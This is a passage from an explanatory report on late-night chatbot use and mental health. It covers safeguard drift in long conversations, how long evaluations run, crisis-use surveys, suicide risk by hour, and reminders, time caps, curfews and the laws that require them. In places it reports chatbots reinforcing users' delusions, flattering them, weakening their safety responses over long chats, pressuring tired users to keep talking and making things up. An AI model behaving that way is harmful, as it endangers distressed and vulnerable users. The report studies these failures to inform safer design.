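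Drift can be harder to notice when a user isn't trying to break the safeguards, and people in distress usually aren't. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of delusion-related language, found that replies that look harmless individually can together reinforce a user's beliefs. Adapting the replies to signs of delusion in the user's messages reduced this effect. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) identifies four ways models' responses develop as a user's delusions grow, which again suggests that drift depends on the model and is not an automatic result of a long conversation.

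The rival explanations predict different patterns of harm. If drift is the cause, harm should rise with the number of messages in one conversation and fall when the user starts a new one. If lost sleep is the cause, harm should depend on the hour, and starting a new conversation at three in the morning would not help. If rumination is the cause, harm should depend on the total time the user spends on a distressing subject across all conversations.

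These differences are less clear among real users, because a new conversation is not always a fresh start. One of the 19 people in the delusional-spiral logs had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another. An experiment could separate the effects more cleanly by giving one group a chatbot that regularly starts afresh from a short, neutral summary, giving another group the ordinary version, and letting both talk for as long as they liked. Drift would be the more likely cause of harm if the first group did better after equally long nights, while the length or the hour would be more likely if both groups did equally badly.

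### How long the tests last

Tests of chatbots rarely last long enough to detect gradual drift in a conversation. Morrin and colleagues argue that most tests grade a single reply, or the last reply in a short scripted exchange, although harmful spirals often last for hundreds of exchanges. They compare this to offering help with alcohol only to people who already have jaundice. They also point out that examiners of trainee doctors assess a whole interview with an actor playing the patient, not just the closing sentence.

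They want tests to cover the whole conversation and record when the first worrying sign appeared, whether the chatbot corrected a false belief when it had the chance, and whether it stood by an early warning later on. On such a test, two chatbots that end on the same refusal could get very different marks. One might have questioned a user's belief in a plot from the third message, while the other agreed with it for an hour and refused only when the user asked how to take revenge.

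Newer tests are only slightly longer. *DistressBench* (2026), a set of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm published in October, has 419 tasks with more than one user message, and nearly all of them have exactly three. *K-Bench* (2026), published in September, argues that a test needs enough time for risk to emerge. It describes an existing test, VERA-MH, that simulates conversations about suicide lasting 20 turns, each consisting of a user message and the chatbot's reply.

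| Test or record | Length |
|---|---|
| *DistressBench*, longer tasks | About 3 turns |
| SIM-VAIL, an automated test described by Morrin and colleagues | Up to 10 turns |
| Psychosis-bench, also described by Morrin and colleagues | 12 turns |
| VERA-MH, described in *K-Bench* | 20 turns |
| OpenAI's test of October 2025 | 40 turns |
| Median conversation in the delusional-spiral logs | 14 messages, or about 7 turns |
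| Longest conversation in those logs | 5,067 messages, or about 2,500 turns |

Short tests therefore cover the typical conversation, even among people who came to harm, but they miss the exceptionally long ones. Each of the 19 people had at least one conversation of 60 turns or more, which is at least 50% longer than the longest test in the table.

### Results for newer models

OpenAI's figure of over 95% reliability in long conversations comes from a test using 40-turn conversations in which someone asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide. According to Morrin and colleagues, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave good responses less often as conversations got longer, while the October version was more consistent. This is good evidence that training can reduce the decline. But the test covers requests that a chatbot should plainly refuse. A model could refuse all of them and still respond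 less well over a long conversation with someone who grows more hopeless but never asks for instructions.

OpenAI's later tests are harder. According to its report on GPT-5.1, they are typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models, and the new model has to recover from them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has also tested whether its models can change course in real conversations that had already drifted. Using existing conversations makes it easier to test at great length, since nobody has to simulate the first hundred messages. These tests measure whether a model can recover from an older model's mistakes, but not whether it would make similar mistakes itself.

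In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The tests used deliberately difficult cases, in which the danger becomes clear only when a late message is read together with earlier ones. OpenAI did not give the underlying rates, but a rate that rises by half cannot have started above two-thirds, or it would now exceed 100%. The earlier version must therefore have failed on at least a third of these cases, well after the October test had shown over 95% reliability on a different set.

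The same update addressed risk that emerges across several conversations. ChatGPT can now keep short factual notes about earlier signs of serious danger for a limited time, and use them when a later request can only be understood with that context. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across separate conversations rose by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. A safeguard that keeps no information between chats cannot detect a decline that spans weeks of separate conversations. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and violence towards others, so they would be less help to someone who is becoming manic without mentioning any of these.

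Anthropic's results also improved up to late 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56% of multi-turn suicide and self-harm scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and Opus 4.5 in 86%. Morrin and colleagues infer that these conversations had about 15 turns, and note that a single overall score cannot show whether replies got worse as a conversation went on.

Anthropic reports that two of its 2026 models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than their predecessors. It largely corrected this by changing the standing instructions that Claude receives on Anthropic's own website, claude.ai. Those instructions would not automatically protect someone who uses the same model through another company's app. In multi-turn tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5, and it found Opus 5 in line with Opus 4.8. Repeated testing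 is more important than any single good score, because a company can fix a weakness in one model and find it again in the next.

A separate system that monitors the conversation may stay reliable better than the model's own training as conversations get longer. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes one built for mental health conversations and reports no significant decline in its performance between conversations of up to ten turns and those of 11 to 18. The result is encouraging, but these are still short conversations, since 18 turns may take less than half an hour.

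### What a steadier chatbot would leave unsolved

If companies succeed in making a chatbot's reply after five hours as careful as its reply after five minutes, they will remove a serious danger for people in a suicidal crisis, who might otherwise get the worst answer late at night, after the replies have been deteriorating for hours. This would also help people with delusions, but only if the early replies were sound, because a chatbot that flatters users from the first message would continue to do so.

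Users would still lose sleep, though a steady chatbot could do something about it. In 2025, OpenAI was already planning for cases such as a user who has not slept for two nights and feels invincible enough to drive around the clock. It wanted ChatGPT to explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest. But even a careful chatbot has less information to act on if the user never mentions being tired.

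Rumination and reassurance-seeking would also remain, since neither depends on bad replies. Long conversations may themselves contribute to both, though the evidence comes from therapy and much shorter tasks, not from hours of chatbot use.

Short conversations in the middle of the night end before a chatbot's safeguards weaken, but they may still make it harder to get back to sleep.

Fixing drift might even make some late-night conversations longer. A person who now stops at two in the morning because the chatbot has lost track of the conversation or begun to repeat itself would have less reason to stop if its replies stayed coherent and relevant all night.

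## What people gain from a chatbot at night

Much of the evidence so far concerns what people may lose by talking to a chatbot at night, especially sleep. But someone who is already awake and feeling suicidal at three in the morning may gain more than they lose.

### What 53 people did in a crisis

Ajmani and colleagues asked each of their 53 respondents about the crisis conversation they remembered best. For 40%, the crisis began with something painful in a relationship, such as a father's death, a partner's affair or a family argument. Another 28% said that an existing mental health condition had got worse, and 25% felt overwhelmed by life in general. Only four people described active suicidal thoughts, and the study did not cover delusions, so it offers little evidence about suicidal crises and none about psychosis.

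A third of the respondents turned to a chatbot because they feared others would judge them. Almost as many (32%) could not reach a professional or a friend at the time, including some who had a regular therapist. About a quarter did not want to burden anyone. One person's crisis was about a boyfriend who was also their only support.

Longer clinic hours would help only some of these people, because others would still fear being judged. A chatbot available only during the day would suit many of them, but it wouldn't help those who have nobody else to talk to at night.

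In the conversations, 44% of respondents mainly vented, 19% asked for advice and 11% wanted information. One respondent got help wording a message to end a friendship, and another, whose heart was racing, asked when to go to hospital. Most (79%) were satisfied with the conversation. The table shows what they did afterwards.

| Next step | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested | 22% |
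| Sought professional care | 20% |
| Talked to a friend or relative | 18% |
| Went to sleep | 16% |
| Contacted a helpline | None |

Ajmani and colleagues report that 60% of respondents went on to take a positive action, which could be using coping skills, seeking professional care or talking to a friend or relative. That figure includes people who used a coping skill alone, such as a breathing exercise, and only 38% sought help from another person. One respondent called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" because it calmed them enough to phone their therapist in the morning.

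The researchers consider going to sleep less desirable than these outcomes, but still a sign that the danger had eased. Because lost sleep can affect mania and paranoia, going to sleep may be one of the better ways for a conversation at two in the morning to end.

The chatbots failed most obviously at getting people to contact helplines. Nobody contacted one, even when the chatbot kept recommending it, and one respondent got so frustrated by the repeated advice that they gave up and went to bed. *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification* reports a similar complaint from people with depression who helped design a chatbot in Hong Kong. Several said that abrupt safety messages interrupted the conversation just when they might have benefited from more empathy. The clinicians involved considered such safeguards essential but wanted a more gradual transition.

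The survey probably makes chatbots look better than they are. The researchers asked about one memorable conversation, which may not have been typical, and nobody whose crisis ended in death could answer. The researchers did not collect transcripts, so they relied on what people remembered from a time of great distress. The findings also do not include the time of any conversation, although the study's title contains the words "late night".

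### Preparing someone to reach another person

Ajmani and colleagues propose that a chatbot's response to a crisis is responsible if it makes the user better prepared to take a positive step, such as contacting a friend or a therapist, and reduces the risk of a harmful one.

The standard draws on a psychological model in which people contemplate a change, then prepare for it, and then act. A clinician told the researchers that people are often contemplating both suicide and getting help at the same time. Someone who writes to a chatbot has shown some willingness to get help, but may not be ready to phone a stranger. The chatbot could help them choose one person to contact and work out what to say. One expert suggested asking whether the user has a place or a person they can go to for support tomorrow.

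A man who cannot bring himself to wake his sister at three in the morning could work with a chatbot on a two-line text to send her at eight. The chatbot could then suggest that he try to sleep. This would end the conversation naturally, much as a plan ends a coaching call with a therapist. If he were in immediate danger, he would need emergency help straight away, and Ajmani and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not suit such cases.

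This standard is harder to meet than user satisfaction. A woman who has a comforting conversation every night for a month and never contacts anyone might give every conversation the top rating, even though the chatbot had replaced other people. The researchers admit that it is hard to separate helpful use from over-reliance. A chatbot company also can't tell from its records whether the man sent the text, and finding out would mean collecting sensitive information about his life outside the app.

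Experts at a January 2026 event described in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* also thought that a chatbot's role should be to connect a distressed person with another person. They considered ChatGPT and Gemini good at sharing reliable resources, but advised against using any chatbot for crisis intervention, partly because chatbots do not consistently recognise a crisis.

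### Suicide risk by the hour

At 3 a.m., the risk of suicide for people who were awake was about five times the average over the whole day. Tubbs, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) estimated this in *Risk for Suicide and Homicide Peaks at Night* by combining records of 78,647 suicides in the United States between 2003 and 2017 with a national survey of when people sleep. More suicides happen around noon than at any other time, but far more people are awake then.

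The risk of suicide per waking person can peak at an hour when the number of suicides does not. Suppose 95% of people are awake at noon and 5% at 3 a.m. If a third as many suicides happened in the 3 a.m. hour as in the noon hour, the risk per waking person would still be more than six times as high at 3 a.m.

The increase at night was larger for young people and for those who had been drinking. Around 4 a.m., it was about three times as large for people aged 15 to 24 as for those aged 45 to 54. The records end five years before ChatGPT's release, so chatbots did not cause this pattern.

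The hour itself may not cause it either. Tubbs and colleagues point out that people with suicidal thoughts are more likely than others to be awake at night. An unusually large share of the few people awake at 3 a.m. are therefore already at risk. The sleep survey covered the general population and can't correct for this.

Smaller studies suggest that individuals do feel worse at night. In *Suicidal Ideation, Cognitive Control, and Sleep in Veterans*, 32 veterans in residential treatment reported their strongest suicidal urges between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. more often than expected. Most of that pattern came from diaries they filled in each morning, when they remembered the night best. Patients interviewed for *Sleep Disturbances, Psychosis Symptoms, and Suicidal Ideation in First Episode Psychosis* also described more suicidal thoughts when awake at night.

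Littlewood, Gooding and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the role of sleep in suicide risk*, interviewed 18 people in north-west England who had experienced depression and suicidal thoughts. The interviewees said that at night they had no company and little to distract them, so they dwelt more on negative thoughts. One woman, who felt she couldn't ring her friends at that hour, said, "I wished the world carried on going 24/7." The researchers concluded that suicide prevention should include services at night. A chatbot offers some of what this woman wanted. Most patients in the French hotline trial said that knowing their hotline was there comforted them, and knowing that a chatbot is there might do the same.

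### Why the hour cuts both ways

At night, people may also be least able to judge what a chatbot tells them. Tubbs, Fernandez and colleagues (2022) propose in *The Mind After Midnight* that the body clock and lost sleep together make people who are awake at night more likely to act in harmful ways. Positive mood is at its lowest between about 1 a.m. and 4 a.m., and negative mood peaks around the same time. People also seem to expect more from risky choices, focus less on the possible downsides, and find it harder to stop themselves.

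The researchers imagine a student who lies awake going over a few unhappy relationships. The student starts to believe that every relationship will fail and begins to think about suicide, which had been inconceivable before, at an hour when nobody else is awake to help.

A weakness of the hypothesis is that, in several of the studies of judgement behind it, researchers kept people awake overnight but tested them the next day. Those studies show how lost sleep affects judgement, which may differ from the effect of being awake at 3 a.m.

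A chatbot's company could help if the student is at risk because of being alone, but it could make things worse if the risk comes from being awake and the chatbot keeps the student up longer. Both may contribute, and the suicide records can't separate their effects, because friends are asleep and judgement is poor at the same hours. A short conversation that calms the student and ends in sleep would help in either case. But a tired person is less likely to notice that a conversation is making things worse, or to end it.

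Some people are awake at night for reasons that have nothing to do with chatbots. In *Beyond Judgment*, Sharmin and Ratna (2026) surveyed 107 mothers and pregnant women about how they used chatbots while caring for a child at night. About 60% used them only for quick information, 21% never used them then, and 20% sometimes or often used them to feel less alone. These women were not necessarily in crisis, but closing the chatbot at midnight would take away some help without giving them more sleep, because the baby would still wake them.

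### Therapy chatbots with staff on call

Trials of chatbots built for therapy provide stronger evidence of benefit. Researchers at Dartmouth College ran the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, Therabot, with 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 participants unlimited access and put the other 104 on a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms fell by an average of 51% in users with depression and 31% in those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder.

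All three groups improved significantly more than people on the waiting list. But those percentages compare users with themselves before treatment, so they include any improvement that would have happened without it. People on a waiting list also get no attention and have little reason to expect to feel better, so part of Therabot's advantage may have come from users receiving any treatment at all.

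Use of Therabot rose in the middle of the night. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior researcher, said that some people wrote to it about insomnia and were "getting their needs met in these moments", according to MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025). *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot*, a small study of a student chatbot, also found that use was concentrated at weekends, late at night and early in the morning.

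The Therabot trial can't show how much nighttime access contributed to its results, because everyone in the treatment group could use the chatbot at all hours. To find out, researchers would need to give another group the same chatbot but turn it off at night. They would also need to record sleep, since a person can feel helped at 3 a.m. and still be exhausted the next day.

The trial's participants also differed from the people at the centre of this debate. The trial excluded anyone receiving treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to its registry entry, Veeva's *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* reports that participants used Therabot for an average of 6.18 hours over four weeks, or about 13 minutes a day.

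Staff also watched over Therabot's users. They intervened 15 times because of safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, 13 times. Together, these came to about one for every 22 hours of conversation. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the study, said that a team must be ready to step in, possibly right away. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that chatbots without clinicians' oversight can become dangerous to people in a crisis.

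A safe night-time service may therefore need clinicians who are awake, which brings back some of the staff shortage that chatbots are supposed to relieve. One clinician could still cover many more users than a therapist can, but would need to respond quickly. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered a safety alert, and staff reviewed every alert within two hours. None of those participants needed staff to contact them, but a two-hour delay would be dangerous for someone about to attempt suicide.

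### 540 hours with "Bhumi"

Abhigna Yerabati, a 25-year-old in Indiana, says a chatbot made her well. She had just finished a master's degree and had supportive friends, but felt lonely, jittery and irritable without knowing why. In WBUR's *Our mental health in the hands of AI*, she describes asking ChatGPT to act as her therapist and best friend, and naming it Bhumi. She used it for 540 hours from 31 October 2024 to the following March, far more than anyone needed to use the chatbot in the Therabot trial.

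That is roughly four hours a day. The total equals 720 therapy sessions of 45 minutes, or almost 14 years of weekly appointments. Yerabati credits the chatbot with her recovery and values being able to talk to it when she feels low at 2 a.m. If she could afford a therapist, she would want to use both.

Her story is hard to reconcile with the view that long use is harmful in itself. Her total was well above the 300 hours that Allan Brooks alleges in his lawsuit, although he describes more than 14 hours a day. Her loneliness might have lifted without the chatbot, and she may now depend on it. But personal accounts of harm have the same weakness, since those people might have become ill without a chatbot. It would be inconsistent to accept their accounts and dismiss hers.

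How she used the chatbot may have mattered more than how long she used it. Michael Alcee, a psychologist who discussed her case on the programme, thought it was important that she had told it to be brutally honest with her. This instruction may not have been enough to make it candid, as it had said in its first reply that it would be her "biggest cheerleader". Another listener, who had used AI to talk about his divorce, said it made things up and was often more infuriating than going through a crisis alone.

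The experts at the National Academy of Medicine event suggested that developers could limit how long each person talks to a chatbot. A one-hour daily limit would have cut Yerabati's use by about three-quarters. She might have recovered just as well, or she might have lost the conversations that helped her most. Her experience is a poor guide to how four hours a day would affect someone becoming manic, because she described loneliness and irritability but did not mention mania, psychosis or suicidal thoughts.

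## Reminders, pauses, time caps and curfews

Those experts suggested a daily limit, but companies and lawmakers have mostly chosen gentler ways to interrupt a person's chatbot use. The argument's fifth premise is that limits would interrupt harmful use without doing greater harm. Whether that is true may depend on the kind of interruption, because each kind is meant to change something different.

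### What each interruption acts on

A break reminder is a dismissible notice that suggests a pause. Someone absorbed in a conversation may not have noticed that it is one in the morning, and a reminder gives them a moment to decide whether to go on. It does much less for someone who knows how late it is and wants to continue, such as a person who is becoming manic.

Pacing means deliberately slowing or spacing a chatbot's replies. It acts on arousal, or how worked up a person is. If each reply took ten minutes to arrive, the woman who asked forty times about her email could get at most six answers an hour, and some of her doubts might fade while she waited. The same delay could be dangerous for someone who needed to know when to call an ambulance.

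A time cap sets a maximum number of minutes or messages per conversation or per day. It could limit rumination by shortening use, but it doesn't account for the time of day, so two hours of use in the afternoon count the same as two hours before dawn.

A curfew targets sleep by blocking use during set hours, usually at night. A nighttime curfew would shut out a woman who wakes at 3 a.m. and types for ten minutes, even if that helps her get back to sleep, but it would not affect a man who talks to a chatbot for six hours every Sunday afternoon.

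Some laws also require a notice that the chatbot is not human, which is meant to limit emotional attachment. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the New York lawmaker Alex Bores said that people know they are talking to an AI but start to react as if it were a person, and that the notice interrupts this process.

### One night under different rules

Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot from 23:00 to 03:00 and has to get up at 07:00. If nothing interrupts the conversation, she can sleep for at most four hours. The table shows when each rule would first take effect, assuming she stays in one conversation and has not used the chatbot earlier in the day.

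| Rule | First acts at | Can she continue in the same app? | Most sleep she could get if she stopped then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-hour reminder | 02:00 | Yes | 5 hours |
| Two-hour reminder | 01:00 | Yes | 6 hours |
| Two-hour daily cap, resetting at midnight | 02:00 | No | 5 hours |
| Two-hour daily cap, resetting at 06:00 | 01:00 | No | 6 hours |
| Midnight curfew | 00:00 | No | 7 hours |

Even if she stopped as soon as the three-hour reminder appeared, she would gain only an hour of sleep. The two-hour reminder would appear at 01:00 and again at 03:00, when she was stopping anyway.

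The effect of the daily cap depends on when it resets. If it resets at midnight, her first hour counts towards one day and the rest towards the next, so she can talk for three hours in a row. If she had already used the chatbot for an hour and a half that afternoon, she would reach the cap at 23:30 but could start again at midnight. A company that wanted its cap to protect sleep could avoid this by resetting it at 06:00.

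Opening a new chat can keep a time limit from triggering if the limit applies to each conversation separately. If she starts one at 01:30, a three-hour timer restarts and would not go off until 04:30. She could avoid the two-hour reminder by opening new chats at 00:45 and 02:30. She might do this without meaning to avoid it, since people often start a new chat when they change the subject.

New York's law has this gap because it does not specify when one interaction ends and another begins, as Mondaq points out. California counts use more strictly for social media. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a law there requires platforms to show young users a health warning after three hours of cumulative active use, and then at least once an hour. Under that method, this woman would get a notice at 02:00 and another at 03:00, however many chats she had opened.

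A cap on use doesn't help if the user switches to another company's chatbot, however that use is counted. A limit set on her phone could cover several apps at once, but she might also own a laptop that it doesn't cover.

### What companies have introduced

In February 2023, soon after launching its Bing chatbot, Microsoft became the first large company to cap conversations with a modern chatbot. It limited users to five turns (a turn is one question and one reply) per conversation and 50 a day, but began to relax the limits within days. Microsoft wanted to stop the chatbot from straying in long conversations, rather than to protect users' sleep. Users who reached the five-turn limit could continue by starting a new conversation, so only the daily limit stopped them from using the chatbot.

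In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it would show ChatGPT users a reminder during long sessions, asking whether it was a good time for a break. Users can keep chatting. OpenAI did not announce a fixed interval for the reminders, and it published no figures at the time on how many people stop when they see one.

The following month it added a form of curfew for teenagers. A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can set quiet hours, during which the teenager cannot use ChatGPT. The curfew does not cover adults or teenagers whose accounts are not linked, and a teenager could get around it with a second account.

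Character.AI went furthest, announcing in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it limited these conversations to two hours a day and planned to reduce the limit in steps. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. The company removed the conversations too soon for the two-hour limit to show much about how a permanent cap would work.

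These measures interrupt people in very different ways. An adult in a manic episode using ChatGPT at 3 a.m. may see a notice and dismiss it with one tap, while a happy 17-year-old can no longer have an open-ended conversation on Character.AI at any hour.

### What the law requires

Laws differ in whom they cover and what the interruption must do. The table draws on the text of California's SB 243 in California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of New York's rule in New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), and the account of China's measures in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Its last row comes from the lawmakers' summary in California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

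| Law | Who is covered | When it acts | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Users the operator knows are minors | At least every three hours | A notice to take a break, and that the chatbot is not human |
| New York | All users | At the start (at most once a day), then at least every three hours | A notice that the user is not communicating with a human |
| China, general rule | Users of companion-style services | Every two consecutive hours | A reminder of how long the person has been using the service |
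| China, minor mode | Users identified as minors | Depends on the limit | Time limits, parental controls and reminders of reality |
| California, Adam's Law | Children | Depends on the limit | Default time limits that only a parent can change |

Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* confirms that New York's notice requirement applies to users of every age. The law therefore covers adults in crisis, but it does not require anyone to suggest that they take a break.

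SB 243 requires a suggestion to stop only for users known to be minors. Among the patients in the published case reports, only the 13-year-old girl in London would have been young enough to receive it. It would have appeared once during each of her five-hour nights with the chatbot, long after she should have been asleep.

Few teenagers would ever see such a reminder in ChatGPT if, as OpenAI reports, fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch. Those few may be the ones who most need interrupting, but a teenager who stays up using ChatGPT for two and a half hours every night would never see the reminder. The requirement also applies "by default", which suggests that users could turn the reminders off.

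Lawyers disagree about who gets China's two-hour reminder. Latham & Watkins say providers must give it when a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction. Just Security says it is a break reminder for anyone who uses a service continuously for two hours, regardless of age. If Latham & Watkins are right, the provider must first recognise that a user is becoming dependent, and someone whose illness was not obvious from their messages might never get a reminder.

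The Chinese measures took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They cover services that imitate a human personality and provide ongoing emotional interaction, but exclude work assistants and services that answer factual questions. The exclusions could leave out people such as the New Hampshire man, who used AI for freelance work, and the woman in San Francisco, who started with everyday questions before she asked about her dead brother.

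California's definition is broader because it depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how a company markets it. Two lawyers, Eichen and Leong, conclude in *Adam's Law* (2026) that it probably includes general-purpose chatbots that can remember past conversations and meet a user's social needs.

The Chinese measures also require providers to offer an easy way to leave, stop promptly when a user asks, and not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. A reminder may achieve nothing if it persuades a tired person to say goodnight but the companion replies that it will be lonely without them.

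### California's next law

Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, will replace California's three-hour reminder. Most of its new duties begin on 1 July 2027. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law.

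The main change is from reminders that a child can ignore to time limits that only a parent can lift. A June 2026 version of the bill set default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours per day, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Having both limits makes sense because a child could get around the one-hour limit by starting a new conversation, and the daily limit alone would let a child spend the full two hours on a single distressing subject.

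The June version also banned push notifications during certain hours, but its listed defaults did not include a block on using the chatbot at night. A child who had not used it during the day could therefore use the whole allowance between two and four in the morning. California's social media rules, as described in another analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, do restrict a child's access by default between midnight and six in the morning, on top of a limit of one hour a day.

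The new law also requires chatbots used by children to have memory of earlier conversations turned off by default. That might reduce attachment, and each new chat would start fresher. But it could also make it harder to notice a decline over several weeks, which ChatGPT now keeps short safety notes to detect. The effect depends largely on whether regulators count such notes as memory.

A time limit for children works only if the operator knows who is a child. Eichen and Leong explain that operators will have to determine each user's age or apply the protections to everyone. Under draft regulations that are likely to set the standard, asking users to state their age would not be enough. In many other states, protections for minors apply only once an operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. Colorado's 2026 law is an exception and also requires operators to estimate users'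 ages.

These laws will produce little public evidence on whether interruptions work. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report how often they referred users to crisis services and how they respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports are not allowed to include anything else, so they will not show how many children stopped after a break reminder. The June version of Adam's Law was more promising because it would have given qualified researchers access to anonymised data from independent audits. In China, providers' safety assessments must include users' ages and how long they use the service, but these assessments go to regulators.

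### Results from games, gambling and phones

No experiment has shown whether interrupting a chatbot conversation protects people in a crisis. Other industries have interrupted their customers for years, with mostly disappointing results.

South Korea had the closest equivalent to a chatbot curfew. From 2011, it barred children under 16 from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. In *Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight* (2017), Lee, Kim and Hong estimated that the policy lengthened sleep by only about a minute and a half a night. South Korea abolished the curfew at the start of 2022.

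A few children could have benefited more than that average suggests. Most children were not playing at midnight anyway, so the curfew could not have given them more sleep. If one child in 20 normally played late and each of those gained half an hour, the average for everyone would also be a minute and a half. But children could get around the rule by borrowing a parent's account or playing phone games, which the curfew mostly did not cover. A child who stops playing at midnight can also do something else instead of sleeping.

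China tried a stricter approach in 2019, when it limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days and three hours on holidays, and banned them from playing between 22:00 and 08:00. Zendle, Flick and colleagues examined more than seven billion hours of play in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023). They counted an account as heavy if someone used it for more than four hours a day on six days of the week. After the rules began, accounts were 1.14 times as likely to be heavy in a given week, an increase the researchers considered too small to matter in practice.

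The Chinese data did not include players' ages, so play by adults, whom the rules did not restrict, could have hidden a fall in heavy play among children. The study also covers only the 2019 rules, not the much tighter ones China introduced in 2021. It is good evidence that the 2019 limits did not reduce heavy play overall, but weaker evidence that they did not reduce it among children.

A forced break can make people more eager to continue. In *Breaks in Play* (2016), Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues had 141 university students play simulated blackjack with no break, a three-minute break or an eight-minute break. The students who had the eight-minute break reported stronger cravings to gamble than those who played without stopping. These were students in a laboratory, and the breaks came with no message, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that suggests sleep. It is still a reason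 to measure how much people want to resume, as well as whether they stopped.

Reminders on their own seem to have very small effects. TikTok introduced a prompt for teenagers who had used its app for an hour that day, but they could enter a passcode and keep watching. According to internal documents that NPR reported on in 2024, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

Limits that people set for themselves have done better. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave some of about 2,000 American smartphone users a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. Those given the tool used social media and other tempting apps for 22 minutes less a day (about 16%), even though they weren't paid to set limits. But they had volunteered for a study about phone use, and most were presumably well when they chose their limits, whereas a person who is already manic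 at two in the morning might not set one.

| Interruption | Who could override it | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean gaming curfew | Nobody, officially | About 1.5 minutes more sleep a night |
| China's 2019 playtime limits | Nobody, officially | No meaningful fall in heavy play |
| TikTok's one-hour prompt | The teenager | About 1.5 minutes less use a day |
| Self-set app limits | The user | About 22 minutes less use a day |

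The same measures might work differently for chatbots than for games. A person who loses access to one game can usually find another just as enjoyable, but someone attached to a particular chatbot may not accept a substitute. A curfew could then save more sleep, because the person would have less reason to stay up, but it could also cause more distress. Someone who mainly wants reassurance may be able to get it from any chatbot or search engine, in which case closing one would achieve little.

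The results are also averages across mostly healthy people. To find out whether an interruption keeps people with bipolar disorder from losing whole nights of sleep, researchers would have to recruit people at risk and record their sleep.

### Slower replies and longer conversations

Pacing could calm a conversation without ending it, and researchers have begun to test it. In *Hear You in Silence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) based a slower chatbot on how good listeners use silence. They analysed ten videos of counselling conversations and found 289 places where a counsellor's timing seemed to serve a purpose.

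Their chatbot adjusted its timing to what the user had just written. It paused briefly after a rigid belief, as if to reflect, and longer after an outpouring of strong emotion, to give the user time to recover. When the user only wanted information, it replied at once. The researchers compared it with a chatbot whose timing did not vary this way. The study had 50 participants, who discussed either a relationship or their career.

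People found the chatbot with varied pauses more human-like, smoother and more interactive. They also shared more about themselves and were more engaged. In the career conversations, they trusted it more emotionally and felt it listened better.

This result is encouraging for anyone designing a pleasant chatbot, but slower replies may not get people to bed, because a user who feels heard may stay longer and grow more attached. The participants were discussing ordinary problems, and the study was not designed to test whether slower replies would calm a person in crisis or help them sleep.

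Pauses can also make advice more persuasive. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted an algorithm's accurate advice more, and followed it more closely, when the algorithm took longer to respond. If the same is true of inaccurate advice, a chatbot that paused before agreeing with a delusion could do more harm than one that agreed immediately.

Jiang and colleagues varied the timing of replies to improve the conversation. A company that wanted to shorten conversations would probably need much longer delays, such as ten minutes between replies after midnight. Some users would give up and go to sleep, and others would open a second chatbot while they waited. Research that Jiang and colleagues cite found that persistently slow replies confuse and irritate people, so they are a poor way to calm someone down.

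### When a notice makes someone feel more alone

Interruptions can themselves do harm. In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argued that one interruption the law already requires, a notice that the chatbot is not human, may be ineffective or even harmful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their opinion paper.

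Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots become strongly attached even though they know their companion is not human. The notices are based on the assumption that people become attached because they forget this. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is not a person who might judge them or gossip about them. Confiding tends to make people feel closer, so a reminder that the listener is a machine could strengthen the attachment the notices are meant to weaken.

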